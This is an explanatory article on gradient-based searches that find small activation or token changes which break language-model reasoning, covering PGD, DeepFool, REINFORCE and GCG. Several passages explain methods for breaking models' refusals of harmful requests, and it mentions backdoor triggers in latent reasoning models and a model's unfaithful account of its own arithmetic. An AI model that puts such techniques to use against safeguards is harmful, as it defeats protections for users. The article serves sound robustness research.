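# Gradient-based search for fragile reasoning in language models

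## What is fragile reasoning, and what inside a language model can be perturbed?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one small piece at a time, and for harder questions many models first write out intermediate steps. Reasoning is fragile if it fails under a change that leaves the problem and its correct answer the same. Such a change is called a perturbation, and it can be made to the text or to the numbers inside the network.

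Ordinary rewording can produce such failures in small models. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, took 677 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths questions, and made a second version of each by swapping the characters' names or rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars". Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts) got the original right and the variant wrong on 28.8% to 45.1% of the pairs. This count leaves out problems that a model got wrong at first and right after the change, so it measures instability more than lost accuracy.

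*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 variations of 100 grade-school problems. The stronger models mostly withstood paraphrasing, typos and formatting changes, but all four broke down when the text contained contradictory instructions.

Both studies created their variations without using the model's internals. In a gradient-based search, a tester with access to the model's weights uses them to calculate which small change would do the most damage. The easiest way to see what the tester can change is to follow one sum through a model.

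### From question to answer

When a model is given the prompt 36+59, a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or single characters from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. A tester can intervene at this stage by replacing or adding tokens, and anyone who can type a question can do this.

The model then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token. A tester with the model's files can add a small vector to an embedding. The result may not match the embedding of any token in the vocabulary, in which case nobody could type it as input.

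From here on, each token position carries a running vector, to which every layer of the network adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. If hₖ is the residual stream at one position after layer k, then

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

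where aₖ comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and mₖ from its feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The vector that the model computes at one position and one layer is an activation. A tester can pause the computation after layer k, replace hₖ by hₖ + δ for some small vector δ, and let the remaining layers carry on. Every later layer takes its input from the same stream, so the effect of δ can reach all of them.

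*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found two parallel computations. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other looks up the last digit of a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9, which is 5. Together they give 95.

The researchers then changed the lookup in a text where it helped the model complete a journal citation with the year 1995. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" pattern with "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. Their tracing method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they made this swap in the model itself, and it shows that changing activations alone can alter the result of an addition.

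After the last layer, another matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, often the most likely one, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

### Written and latent reasoning

On a longer problem, the model may first write out its steps, called a chain of thought, such as "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so 95". Each token in these steps goes back into the model as an embedding and can influence everything that follows, so changing the steps is another way to perturb the model. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that inserting a mathematical error into the chain of thought lowers accuracy by 56% for Google's Gemma 3 4B and by 7% for OpenAI's much larger GPT 5.2.

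A latent reasoning model replaces some or all of its written reasoning steps with vectors. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced one such model, Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). A model that reasons in writing turns the last-layer vector h at each position into scores, chooses a token x, and takes the embedding of x as its next input. During latent reasoning, Coconut uses h itself as the next input embedding. It then returns to words for any remaining steps and the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes CODI, a related system that compresses written reasoning into such vectors during training.

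When a model writes out its reasoning, choosing a token discards most of what h contains. A change to h that is too small to alter the choice therefore never reaches the next input embedding, although attention can still pick up traces of it from the earlier position. A latent model passes on the whole change. Its feedback loop also has no abrupt choice between tokens, so a tester can calculate how the answer's score depends on any number in the chain, back through every reasoning step. With written reasoning, that calculation stops at each token the model picks.

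### What counts as a failure

Han and colleagues define a flip for a problem q with correct answer a*, a variant q′, and a model whose answer to q is f(q). A flip occurs when f(q) = a* and f(q′) ≠ a*. The test requires q and q′ to have the same correct answer. Changing 36+59 to 36+58, for example, changes the correct answer from 95 to 94. A model that still answers 95 might have memorised the original, but the tester has set a new problem. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) leaves the numbers unchanged for this reason.

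Golsefid accepts a variation only after automated checks confirm that it preserves the numbers and the correct answer. Golsefid makes one deliberate exception for a family of questions that have no answer, where the correct response becomes a refusal and the scoring changes to match.

Activation changes need the same care, even though the wording of the question stays the same. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. The model answered Sacramento, which is the correct answer to a different question and so doesn't show that its reasoning is fragile. A tester who uses a large enough δ may also change the question by accident. A wrong answer after an activation change is therefore weak evidence of fragility unless δ is small, and even then there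 is some doubt about whether the altered state still represents the original problem.

A model's working can also contain errors when its final answer is right. Suppose a perturbed model writes "6 + 9 = 16, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so 95". A test that compares only final answers will miss the mistake in 6 + 9. Hao and colleagues scored the final answer and the reasoning path separately on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver has to find a path through a web of stated facts. Their path scoring has a separate category for paths that use links not stated in the puzzle.

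Wrong reasoning of this kind differs from unfaithful reasoning, in which the model's account does not match how it got its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Those steps are correct arithmetic, but they do not resemble the computations the researchers had traced in the model, which estimated the sum's rough size and found its last digit.

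### Why search, when one could sample?

The search for small damaging changes comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They approximated it by numerical optimisation and called the altered images adversarial examples. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person. On handwritten digits, optimised changes reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as large, which made the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%.

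A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose one unit of a network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum moves by εmn. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.5 and shifts of 0.01, it moves by 5. If the same shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.16.

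The gradient supplies the right signs. It gives, for each input number, the rate at which the model's error grows as that number increases.

The same accumulation is possible in activations. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, argued that perturbing activations makes a language model exactly analogous to an image classifier, because activations, unlike tokens, vary continuously. An activation of 512 numbers at 16 bits each gives the tester 8,192 bits to adjust, while the choice of one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 16.

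A fixed test set has the same weakness as random noise, because nobody chose its variations to target the particular model. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares random and optimised perturbations on LVR, a latent reasoning model that answers questions about images. Both kinds could change each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. On one benchmark, LVR answered 72% of questions correctly from clean images, and 64% stayed correct under all 50 random perturbations. Optimising the perturbation for up to 50 steps per image reduced accuracy to 0.33%. The random trials alone would have made the model look fairly stable.

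### How large a change, and how hard a search

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the problem as finding the perturbation δ, within a set S of allowed perturbations, that makes the model's error on x + δ as large as possible. Many later searches share this form. The paper searches for δ using projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and projects the result back into S after each one.

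The perturbation budget is how large a change S allows. The search budget is separate, and is how much effort the tester puts into searching S, measured in steps, restarts, candidates, and computing time. Mądry and colleagues warned that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the worst case.

Chen and colleagues set both a perturbation budget and a search budget in their text experiments. They put a short string of tokens in front of a maths problem and optimised the string to cause a wrong answer. The perturbation budget was a prefix of three tokens, or five in a second series. The search budget for the latent reasoning models was 30 rounds of 40 candidate prefixes, so at most 1,200 per problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token prefixes. Gradients steer the search towards promising ones, but if all 1,200 candidates fail, the tester has only indirect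 evidence about the rest.

Raising the perturbation budget tests a stronger claim about the model, while raising the search budget tests the same claim more thoroughly. A score means little without both budgets, and their effects can be hard to separate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, kept 60.67% accuracy on GSM8K against three-token prefixes and 61.44% against five-token ones. The difference is well within the variation between runs, but two extra tokens should help an attacker if they have any effect, and here they did not. The search effort may have limited the attack more than the model's resistance did.

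### Who can run such a search

Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, and editing activations requires control over the program that runs the model. Having both is called white-box access. Developers have it for their own models, and anyone with suitable hardware has it for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Han and colleagues, for example, did their layer-by-layer experiments on a university computing cluster.

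Black-box testers can only send inputs and look at outputs. Customers of closed commercial models normally have only this access. Fort points to a partial exception in systems that insert retrieved documents or images into the model directly as vectors, which gives whoever controls those sources some control over the activations. Outside researchers who want gradients have to use models with open weights, and small models are more practical because the searches take a lot of compute. The latent text models that Chen and colleagues attacked have between 124 million and roughly 2 billion parameters.

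## How does a gradient search find an activation change that breaks an answer?

The easiest case is a question whose answer is the next token. For example, given "36+59=", the model would output 95. The tester wants a small vector δ that changes this output when added to the residual stream partway through the model.

The search uses backpropagation to find which way to change the activations. Developers use it in training to calculate how a network's error depends on each of its weights, and then adjust the weights to reduce the error. A tester instead keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the error depends on each number in the activation change δ, and adjusts δ to increase the error.

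### The search, step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used on images, works on activations with little change:

1. Choose a layer, the token positions to change, and a maximum length ε for δ. Start δ at zero or at a random point within that limit.
2. Run the model on the question as far as the chosen layer, add δ to the residual stream at the chosen positions, and run the remaining layers.
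3. Compute a loss, a single number that rises as the answer gets worse.
4. Work backwards from the loss through the later layers to δ. This gives the gradient g, which has one entry for each number in δ.
5. Move δ a short distance α in the direction of g.
6. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a set number of times. Then start again from another random point, and keep the best result.
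8. Let the model write its answer freely with δ in place, and check whether that answer is wrong.

Steps 5 and 6 fit on one line:

δ ← Project(δ + α g/‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the L2 length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing g by ‖g‖ gives every step length α, however steep the loss is. "Project" leaves δ unchanged if its length is at most ε, and otherwise shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. For example, if ε is 1 and a step brings δ to a length of 1.25, the projection multiplies every entry of δ by 0.8.

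A cheaper search takes a single step and keeps only the sign of each entry of g:

δ = ε sign(g)

This ε limits the change to each entry, not the overall length of the change, so the two budgets are not interchangeable. In 4,096 dimensions, changing every entry by 0.01 gives an L2 length of 0.64. Chen and colleagues used sign steps in their image search but repeated them until the model answered wrongly, clipping each pixel's total change to the limit after every step.

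In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the L2 search on the residual streams of Meta's open-weight models Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to train the models to resist the changes it found. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the one-step sign version. Both teams wanted to break refusals of harmful requests rather than reasoning, but the search works the same way for either.

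Fort ran 300 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each number in δ, and set no limit on the length of δ. His results therefore show how much control an attacker can gain by changing activations, but they don't show how small a change would be enough.

### The worst change or the smallest one

PGD searches for the most damaging δ up to a given size. It maximises L(h + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where h is the original activation and L is the loss. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) states the problem this way for a hidden layer.

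A tester can also search for the shortest δ that changes the answer. PGD at one size gives only a pass or a fail, while the length of the shortest δ measures how close each answer is to changing. The tester can estimate this length by running PGD at several sizes and taking the smallest that works. The estimate is an upper bound, because a better search might find a shorter δ.

In a linear model the distance follows from two numbers. Let m(h) be the margin, the score of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer. Suppose that 95 leads 94 by 2 points, and that the gradient of the margin, ∇m, has length 4. For a small change,

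m(h + δ) ≈ m(h) + ∇m · δ

with an error that grows as the square of the length of δ. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses this approximation for changes to a model's weights and notes that it also covers changes to activations.

If the model is exactly linear, moving a distance t straight against the gradient lowers the margin by 4t, so the margin reaches zero at t = 0.5. No shorter vector brings it to zero, because no other direction lowers the margin as fast. In general, the length of the smallest change is the margin divided by the length of its gradient. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used this formula for image classifiers. The two answers tie at exactly 0.5, so the DeepFool method lengthens the final vector by 2% to change the answer.

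A random direction does far worse. In 4,096 dimensions, it is almost at right angles to the gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. A move of length t then lowers the margin by only 4t/64, so reaching zero takes a length of 32, which is 64 times the minimum. If the tester can move either way along each random direction, about a third of directions need a length below 32, and half need more than 47.

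*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves the square-root rule for linear classifiers and extends it to those with slightly curved decision boundaries. It also covers a tester who picks random directions and searches for the best combination of them. With 41 directions out of 4,096, or 1% of the space, the required length in the example falls from 32 for random noise to about 5.

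Language models show the same dependence on direction, though less neatly. Gu and colleagues plotted the loss of Llama 3.2 3B on 20 prompts and found that it curved much more sharply along the gradient-based direction than along a random one. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compared activation changes of equal size in opposite directions in Google's Gemma and found that they developed differently in the later layers. The paper also points out that two rewordings of a question can both move the activations a long way while only one changes the answer.

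### How big is 0.5?

Whether a change of length 0.5 is small depends on the length of the activation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports activations about 1,640 long in one small model. A change of 0.5 would be 0.03% of that length, and even the random vector of length 32 would be only 2%. In the same model, adding a vector of length 500 (31% of the activation's length) along a direction linked to refusals changed the first token of about half the answers. Activation lengths differ considerably between models, so a tester has to set ε for each one.

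Gu and colleagues rescaled each perturbation to have the same mean and standard deviation as the original activation. Without this step, Llama models tended to produce garbled text. But two vectors with the same number of entries, mean and standard deviation also have the same length, so each perturbation was as long as the original activation, which is hard to call small.

Casper and colleagues used a different safeguard, clipping the activations after each change to the range between the lowest and highest values in the unperturbed batch. They also tried measuring each change's length relative to the usual spread of each entry, since some entries vary far more than others, but saw no clear difference in their results.

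### When one step is not enough

The figure of 0.5 assumed that the gradient stays the same as δ grows. In a deep network it changes, because each layer responds differently to an altered input. A small made-up example shows what can go wrong. Let x be the distance moved against the original gradient, let y be the distance in one direction at right angles to it, and suppose that the margin is

m = 2 − 4x + 3x² − 6xy

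At the starting point the margin is 2 and the gradient has length 4, as before, so the linear formula again gives a step of 0.5. But at x = 0.5 the margin is still 0.75. Further in the same direction, it falls to a minimum of 0.67 and then rises, so no single step along the original gradient breaks this answer.

A tester who recalculates the gradient at x = 0.5 finds that the margin now falls three times as fast along y as along x. Applying the linear formula again from there gives x = 0.575, y = 0.225, where the margin is slightly below zero and the answer has flipped. The total change has length 0.62.

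This is how DeepFool works on curved boundaries. It treats the network as linear, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes. It isn't guaranteed to find the shortest vector, and in this example it doesn't, since a smaller change of about 0.54 would also have flipped the answer. PGD with ε set to 0.55 and enough steps could find that smaller change.

On real image networks, taking several steps found much smaller changes than taking one. For GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's length, against 4.7% for the one-step sign method. Part of that difference comes from how the methods were compared. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one sign-step size for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, and measured the change by its L2 length, although the sign method was designed for per-pixel limits. But they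 also found that on some datasets, even very large sign steps left some images correctly classified, as in the example above.

Mądry and colleagues saw another effect of curvature in their image networks. Some of the damaging perturbations that PGD found pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a search that followed only that gradient would have missed them. Gradients can also be close to zero or misleading over a whole region, which is called gradient masking. Taking more steps may not help in that case.

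### Which score to attack

So far the loss has been the negative margin. Many searches use a different loss, and each loss can make the search stall in a different way.

A tester can lower the probability of the correct answer, say 95, but the model may still give it. The probability of 95 can fall from 90% to 40% and the model will still write 95 if the lost 50 percentage points are spread over many wrong answers. Raising the probability of a chosen wrong answer, such as 94, can also fail, because 94 can rise from 1% to 45% while 95 remains more likely at 50%. In their text search, Chen and colleagues maximise the probability of the chosen wrong answer minus that of the correct one, which is positive only when the wrong answer is more likely. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise did both when attacking refusals, making a harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely.

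The wrong answer with the highest score doesn't always need the smallest activation change. Suppose 94 trails the correct answer by 2 points and the gradient of that gap has length 4, while 85 trails by 3 points and its gradient has length 10. In a linear model, reaching 94 takes a change of 0.5, but reaching 85 takes only 0.3. DeepFool makes this comparison for every label at every step. Each comparison needs its own gradient, which would be very slow with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so someone testing a language model would normally pick a few plausible wrong answers.

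Gu and colleagues also measured how unlikely the model's original response became under perturbation. This measure doesn't require choosing a target, and it works for a response of any length. It suits refusals, because a reply to a harmful request either refuses or complies, so moving away from one usually means moving towards the other. It suits arithmetic less well, because a model that was going to write "The answer is 95" may instead write "36 plus 59 makes 95", which is a different response but still correct.

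To strengthen their attack, Gu and colleagues calculated gradients from a chosen harmful reply. They found that these gradients broke refusals more often than gradients calculated from a refusal. But their published formula adds the gradient of the harmful reply's loss, which should make that reply less likely. Unless the plus sign is a misprint, the result is hard to use as evidence for either objective.

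### Why written reasoning blocks the gradient

A model that reasons in writing may produce hundreds of tokens before its answer. Suppose that δ changes an activation while the model reads the question, and that the model later writes "6 + 9 =" in its reasoning. As δ grows, the probability of 15 as the next token falls smoothly, say from 90% to 60%, but the model still writes 15. When δ grows a little more, 16 becomes the most likely token, so the model writes 16 and all the later steps build on it.

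As δ changes, the chosen token therefore stays the same until it jumps to another token. The gradient is zero between jumps and undefined at them. It still captures some of δ's influence through attention, but it leaves out the effect of writing a different reasoning step, which a search for broken reasoning needs. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities, as many chatbots do, doesn't remove the problem, because the sampled token still changes in jumps.

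The usual way round this is teacher forcing. The tester fixes a complete text y in advance, with the reasoning and the answer, places it after the question q, and has the model score each token given the ones before it:

L(δ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, δ)

The tokens are now constants, so nothing interrupts the gradient, and a single run through the model scores the whole text. The tester lowers L to make y more likely or raises it to make y less likely. Fort used this loss, averaged over the tokens, to force models to produce random strings. He counted an attempt as successful only if the model then produced the string on its own, choosing the most likely token at each step.

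That check matters because a model can score well on the fixed text and still get the first token wrong. Suppose a model is almost certain of the last 99 tokens in a 100-token text, but gives the first one a probability of 40% and some other token 60%. The average loss is about 0.009, which looks nearly perfect. But when the model generates its own text, it departs from the fixed text at the first token and may never return to it.

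In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) attacked the refusals of Google's Gemma 1.1 7B. They optimised a prompt until the model had a more than 60% chance of opening with an agreeable phrase they had chosen, but the model then finished the reply harmlessly.

For reasoning, the tester has to decide which chain of thought to hold fixed. If the correct chain is fixed, the text already states that 6 + 9 = 15, and the model only has to finish the last step. The search then doesn't reward a δ that would have made the model write 16. Even if the search does push the final answer to 94, the perturbed model may still reach 95 in free generation, because it can write a different chain. Fixing a wrong chain, such as "6 + 9 = 16, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so 96", tests for only one of many possible mistakes.

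Free generation at the end of the search removes false successes, but it doesn't recover model failures that the search missed because it was scoring the wrong text. Teacher forcing therefore tends to make a model look more robust than it is.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed text with responses that the model actually produces. Their method comes from REINFORCE, an algorithm for learning by trial and error. They applied it to prompts, but the same mathematics works for δ. If R(y) is a reward, equal to 1 when response y ends in a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the expected reward is the average of

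R(y) ∇ log p(y | q, δ)

over responses sampled from the perturbed model. Each response is a fixed text once the model has written it, so its log-probability has an ordinary gradient. The reward doesn't need one, and a program that checks the final answer is enough.

To reduce noise, Geisler and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other samples from each sample's reward. Suppose the model writes four solutions and gets one wrong. The wrong solution has a weight of 1 and each correct one has a weight of −1/3, so the next step makes the mistake more likely and the correct solutions less likely.

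If all four solutions are correct, every weight is zero and the search has no direction. Attacks on refusals often start with this problem, because the model refuses every time. Geisler and colleagues included a ready-made harmful reply among the samples and added a small constant that pushes the search away from what the model currently writes. Someone testing arithmetic could similarly include a wrong solution.

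With the rest of the attack unchanged, the new objective roughly doubled the success rate against Llama 3 8B and raised it from 2% to 50% against a version with a special defence. Anyone who had tested only with the fixed text would have thought the defended model almost unbreakable. The drawback is that the model has to write new responses at every step. Geisler and colleagues kept this manageable by using at most four samples of 128 tokens, which is short for a chain of thought.

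### Why latent reasoning lets the gradient through

A latent reasoning model such as Coconut passes vectors from one reasoning step to the next, so the staircase disappears. If z₁, …, zₙ are its latent steps, the main part of the gradient is a product:

(∂m/∂zₙ) (∂zₙ/∂zₙ₋₁) … (∂z₂/∂z₁) (∂z₁/∂δ)

Each factor describes how strongly one step responds to the previous one, and further terms cover the direct connections that attention makes between non-adjacent steps. The tester doesn't need to guess the chain in advance, because the gradient follows the one the model actually computes. Hao and colleagues rely on the same property to train Coconut. With n latent steps, they must run the model n + 1 times in sequence, so a longer latent chain makes every search step slower. If the model goes back to generating words before its answer, the earlier obstacle returns from that point on.

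A product of many factors can grow or shrink quickly. If each of six steps enlarges a change by 50%, the change ends up about 11 times as large. If each step shrinks it by 30%, about 12% is left. Coconut normalises its vectors before feeding them back, which limits their length but not how much their direction can change.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) showed that such growth is possible. Parekh trained latent reasoning models to respond to a hidden trigger, a single altered embedding at the input, which the models' repeated passes amplified into a wrong answer at least 99% of the time. An ordinary model, without that training, might damp the same change.

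A gradient can also pass through a latent step that hardly affects the answer. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models to reason in writing and in Coconut's style, and looked for the smallest change that would make harmful requests register as harmless. In Llama 3 8B, changing the written reasoning tokens had the intended effect on the output in 50% of cases, compared with 5% for the latent tokens. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 12% and 10%.

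Zhang and colleagues, however, targeted a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one concept in the activations, rather than the output directly. A latent vector might be stable along the probe's direction but fragile along another, so the low figures are weaker evidence of stability than a failed search on the answer itself would be.

In their image experiments, Chen and colleagues computed the loss at the punctuation mark that ends the question, before latent reasoning begins, and pushed the model towards a wrong answer there. This works well if the later steps do little to revise that early answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons in writing has more chances to correct the error. Their attack may therefore have suited the latent models better than the written-reasoning model they compared them with, and some of the difference in robustness could come from the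 choice of loss.

### What the tester's settings change

Two careful testers can search the same model with the same ε and get different results, because several other settings affect what a search can find.

A change in an early layer passes through more of the network, so it can grow more, but the loss is also more curved. After the last layer, only a normalisation and the output matrix remain, and the linear formula is nearly exact. But a change there affects only the choice of the next token. It can make the model write 94 without disturbing the addition that led to 95, so it shows little about the reasoning. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and chose fairly early ones in language models, such as layer 3 of 24. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from changing four layers at once, each with its own limit, which also allowed a larger total change. Both teams chose layers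 based on how well the models turned out after training, and reasoning may break more easily at other layers.

In most language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a change near the beginning of a question can affect how the model processes the end, but not the reverse. Fort altered the activation of the first token in a model with 70 million parameters and measured how many later tokens he could control. Inserting up to 100 tokens of other text between the altered token and the ones he was trying to control made no visible difference, but inserting 2,000 reduced the number he could control from about 24 to about 8. He did not limit the size of his changes, and the effect of small ones may fade sooner.

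If δ covers several positions, the definition of ε must also specify whether it limits the change at each position or the combined change. With ten positions, a limit of 1 on each allows a total length of about 3.2, more than three times what a joint limit of 1 allows.

The step size and number of steps limit how far a search can go. With ε = 1 and steps of 0.01, a search that starts at zero and stops after 50 steps can't get further than 0.5. If it fails, the result will still be reported for ε = 1, even though the search never tested changes between 0.5 and 1. Very large steps can jump back and forth over a narrow region where the answer breaks.

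Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 different starting points on each of several images. The final losses were all similar, which suggests that a few restarts would have been enough to judge how much damage was possible. But the perturbations were far apart and nearly at right angles to one another. A damaging δ is therefore probably one of many, and a tester should be cautious about interpreting that particular vector. These experiments used small image networks, and a loss that depends on a long chain of reasoning may be much less regular.

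**Repeated injection.** A tester can add δ once, while the model reads the question, or add it again for every token the model writes. Gu and colleagues added it for every token and found that the perturbed model's predictions drifted further from the original ones as the text went on, and that attacks were more successful on longer outputs. With repeated injection, a model writing a 200-token solution receives 200 changes, each within the limit. A failure under these conditions supports a much weaker claim than a failure after a single change of the same size.

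Random vectors are a useful control for all of these settings. If random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and positions and equally often, break the answer nearly as frequently as gradient-based ones, then the breaks are mostly due to the size of the change, and choosing its direction by gradient adds little. In Gu and colleagues' attacks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, random vectors broke 41% of refusals at the most vulnerable layer, compared with 82% for gradient-based vectors.

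## How does the search carry over from activations to text?

A search over activations can change δ by any small amount, so it can move gradually towards a wrong answer. Text can only change in whole tokens, and the point halfway between the embeddings of "sum" and "total" does not correspond to a word.

One shortcut is to let the search use any vectors as embeddings, then replace each one with the nearest real token. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zurich, Akar (2026) tried this with sets of 20 embeddings that made small models answer English questions in German in up to 97% of cases. The resulting strings of tokens produced no German answers.

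The tester can't try every string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change just one token in a string of 20, and each needs its own run of the model.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used gradients to cut that million down to a few hundred. They wanted strings that make chatbots comply with harmful requests, but their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), works with other losses too. It minimises the loss, so for the sum the tester could use the score of 95 minus the score of 94. The search then goes as follows:

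1. Start with any string, such as a row of x's, next to the question.
2. Run the model and work backwards from the loss to the embedding at each position in the string. This gives a gradient g for each position.
3. Use g to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss at that position, and shortlist the best k.
4. Pick B swaps at random from the shortlists, each changing one token, and run the model on all B strings.
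5. Keep the string with the lowest measured loss and go back to step 2.

The estimate in step 3 is the linear formula again. If the current token has embedding u and the candidate has embedding w, then

L(new) ≈ L(old) + g · (w − u)

One backward pass gives g for every position, and multiplying g by the embedding table gives estimates for the whole vocabulary at once. Zou and colleagues write this calculation as a gradient with respect to a list that has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the current token and 0 for all others.

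Akar's search uses strings of 20 tokens, with a shortlist of 256 replacements for each token. Together the shortlists hold 5,120 of the million possible swaps, and the model tests 512 of those, or a tenth, at each step. Over 250 steps, that makes 128,000 candidate runs for one question. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) identifies these runs as the most time-consuming part of GCG.

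Spreading the candidates over all positions, as GCG does, makes a large difference. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, chooses one position at each step and tests replacements only there. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the chatbot Vicuna 7B output exact strings, AutoPrompt succeeded in 25% of cases and GCG in 88%.

The search is greedy because it takes the best swap it has found, so it can easily miss two swaps that only help together. It can also produce a string that changes the problem, such as "minus 1", so the tester has to check for that. The tester should also run the final string through the tokeniser again as text, because a tokeniser may merge two neighbouring tokens, such as "4" and "2", into one.

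### Where the estimate goes wrong

The gradient describes very small moves, while a swap takes the embedding all the way to another token. Suppose the loss is 3, and let t run from 0 at the current token to 1 at the new one. For two candidates, the loss along the way might be

A: 3 − 2t + 3t²

B: 3 + t − 2t²

At t = 0, the loss falls towards A and rises towards B, and the linear formula predicts a loss of 1 for A and 4 for B. The actual losses at t = 1 are 4 for A and 2 for B, so a search that follows the gradient would choose the swap to A, which raises the loss, over the swap to B, which lowers it.

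GCG can correct only the first mistake, because it runs the model only on shortlisted candidates. If A makes the shortlist, running the model shows that A is a bad choice, but GCG never tests B if B is left off.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how common such mistakes are in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Its search was for prompts that strongly activate particular features, which are directions in the residual stream that respond to certain kinds of input. The numbers may be different for a search for wrong answers.

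Cardoso and colleagues collected swaps that had improved a prompt and checked how the gradient had ranked them. Among swaps drawn from a shortlist of 1,024 tokens, the improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so a higher-ranked token was hardly more likely to help. The largest improvements clustered near the top, which is probably why GCG works at all. They also tried tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that point in the text. Many of these improved the prompt despite a poor gradient rank, and the most underrated were mainly punctuation and formatting.

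The outcome of a search therefore depends heavily on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated GCG from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest value found in ordinary text. Starting from model-written text beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. For features in the last layers, a gradient-free search did slightly better than GCG.

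Their own method takes half of its swaps from the model's predictions, and it reached higher activations than GCG for 70% of 486 features. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that models fail to handle properly, instead compares only tokens in a small neighbourhood, where the linear estimate is more accurate. This means the search can't jump to a distant token in one step.

### How much can a token control?

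Even a perfect search over text would have less control over a model's output than a search over activations. In 2023, Fort proposed measuring the difference by counting how many output tokens an attacker can dictate exactly. He published the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR as *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (2025).

Suppose the attacker controls the activations at a positions, each consisting of d numbers with p bits. That is adp bits of input. Dictating one token out of a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits, so dictating t tokens takes t log₂V bits. Fort assumes that every bit of output costs the same number of input bits, χ, which he calls the attack resistance. The attacker runs out of input bits when

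adp = χ t log₂V

Solving for t gives t = κa, where

κ = dp / (χ log₂V)

Here κ is the number of output tokens that the attacker can dictate per position. With d = 512 and p = 16, one position holds 8,192 bits, and with V = 50,000, one output token takes 15.6 bits. The attacker could therefore dictate 525 tokens per position if no bits were wasted. With χ = 20, the attacker can dictate about 26.

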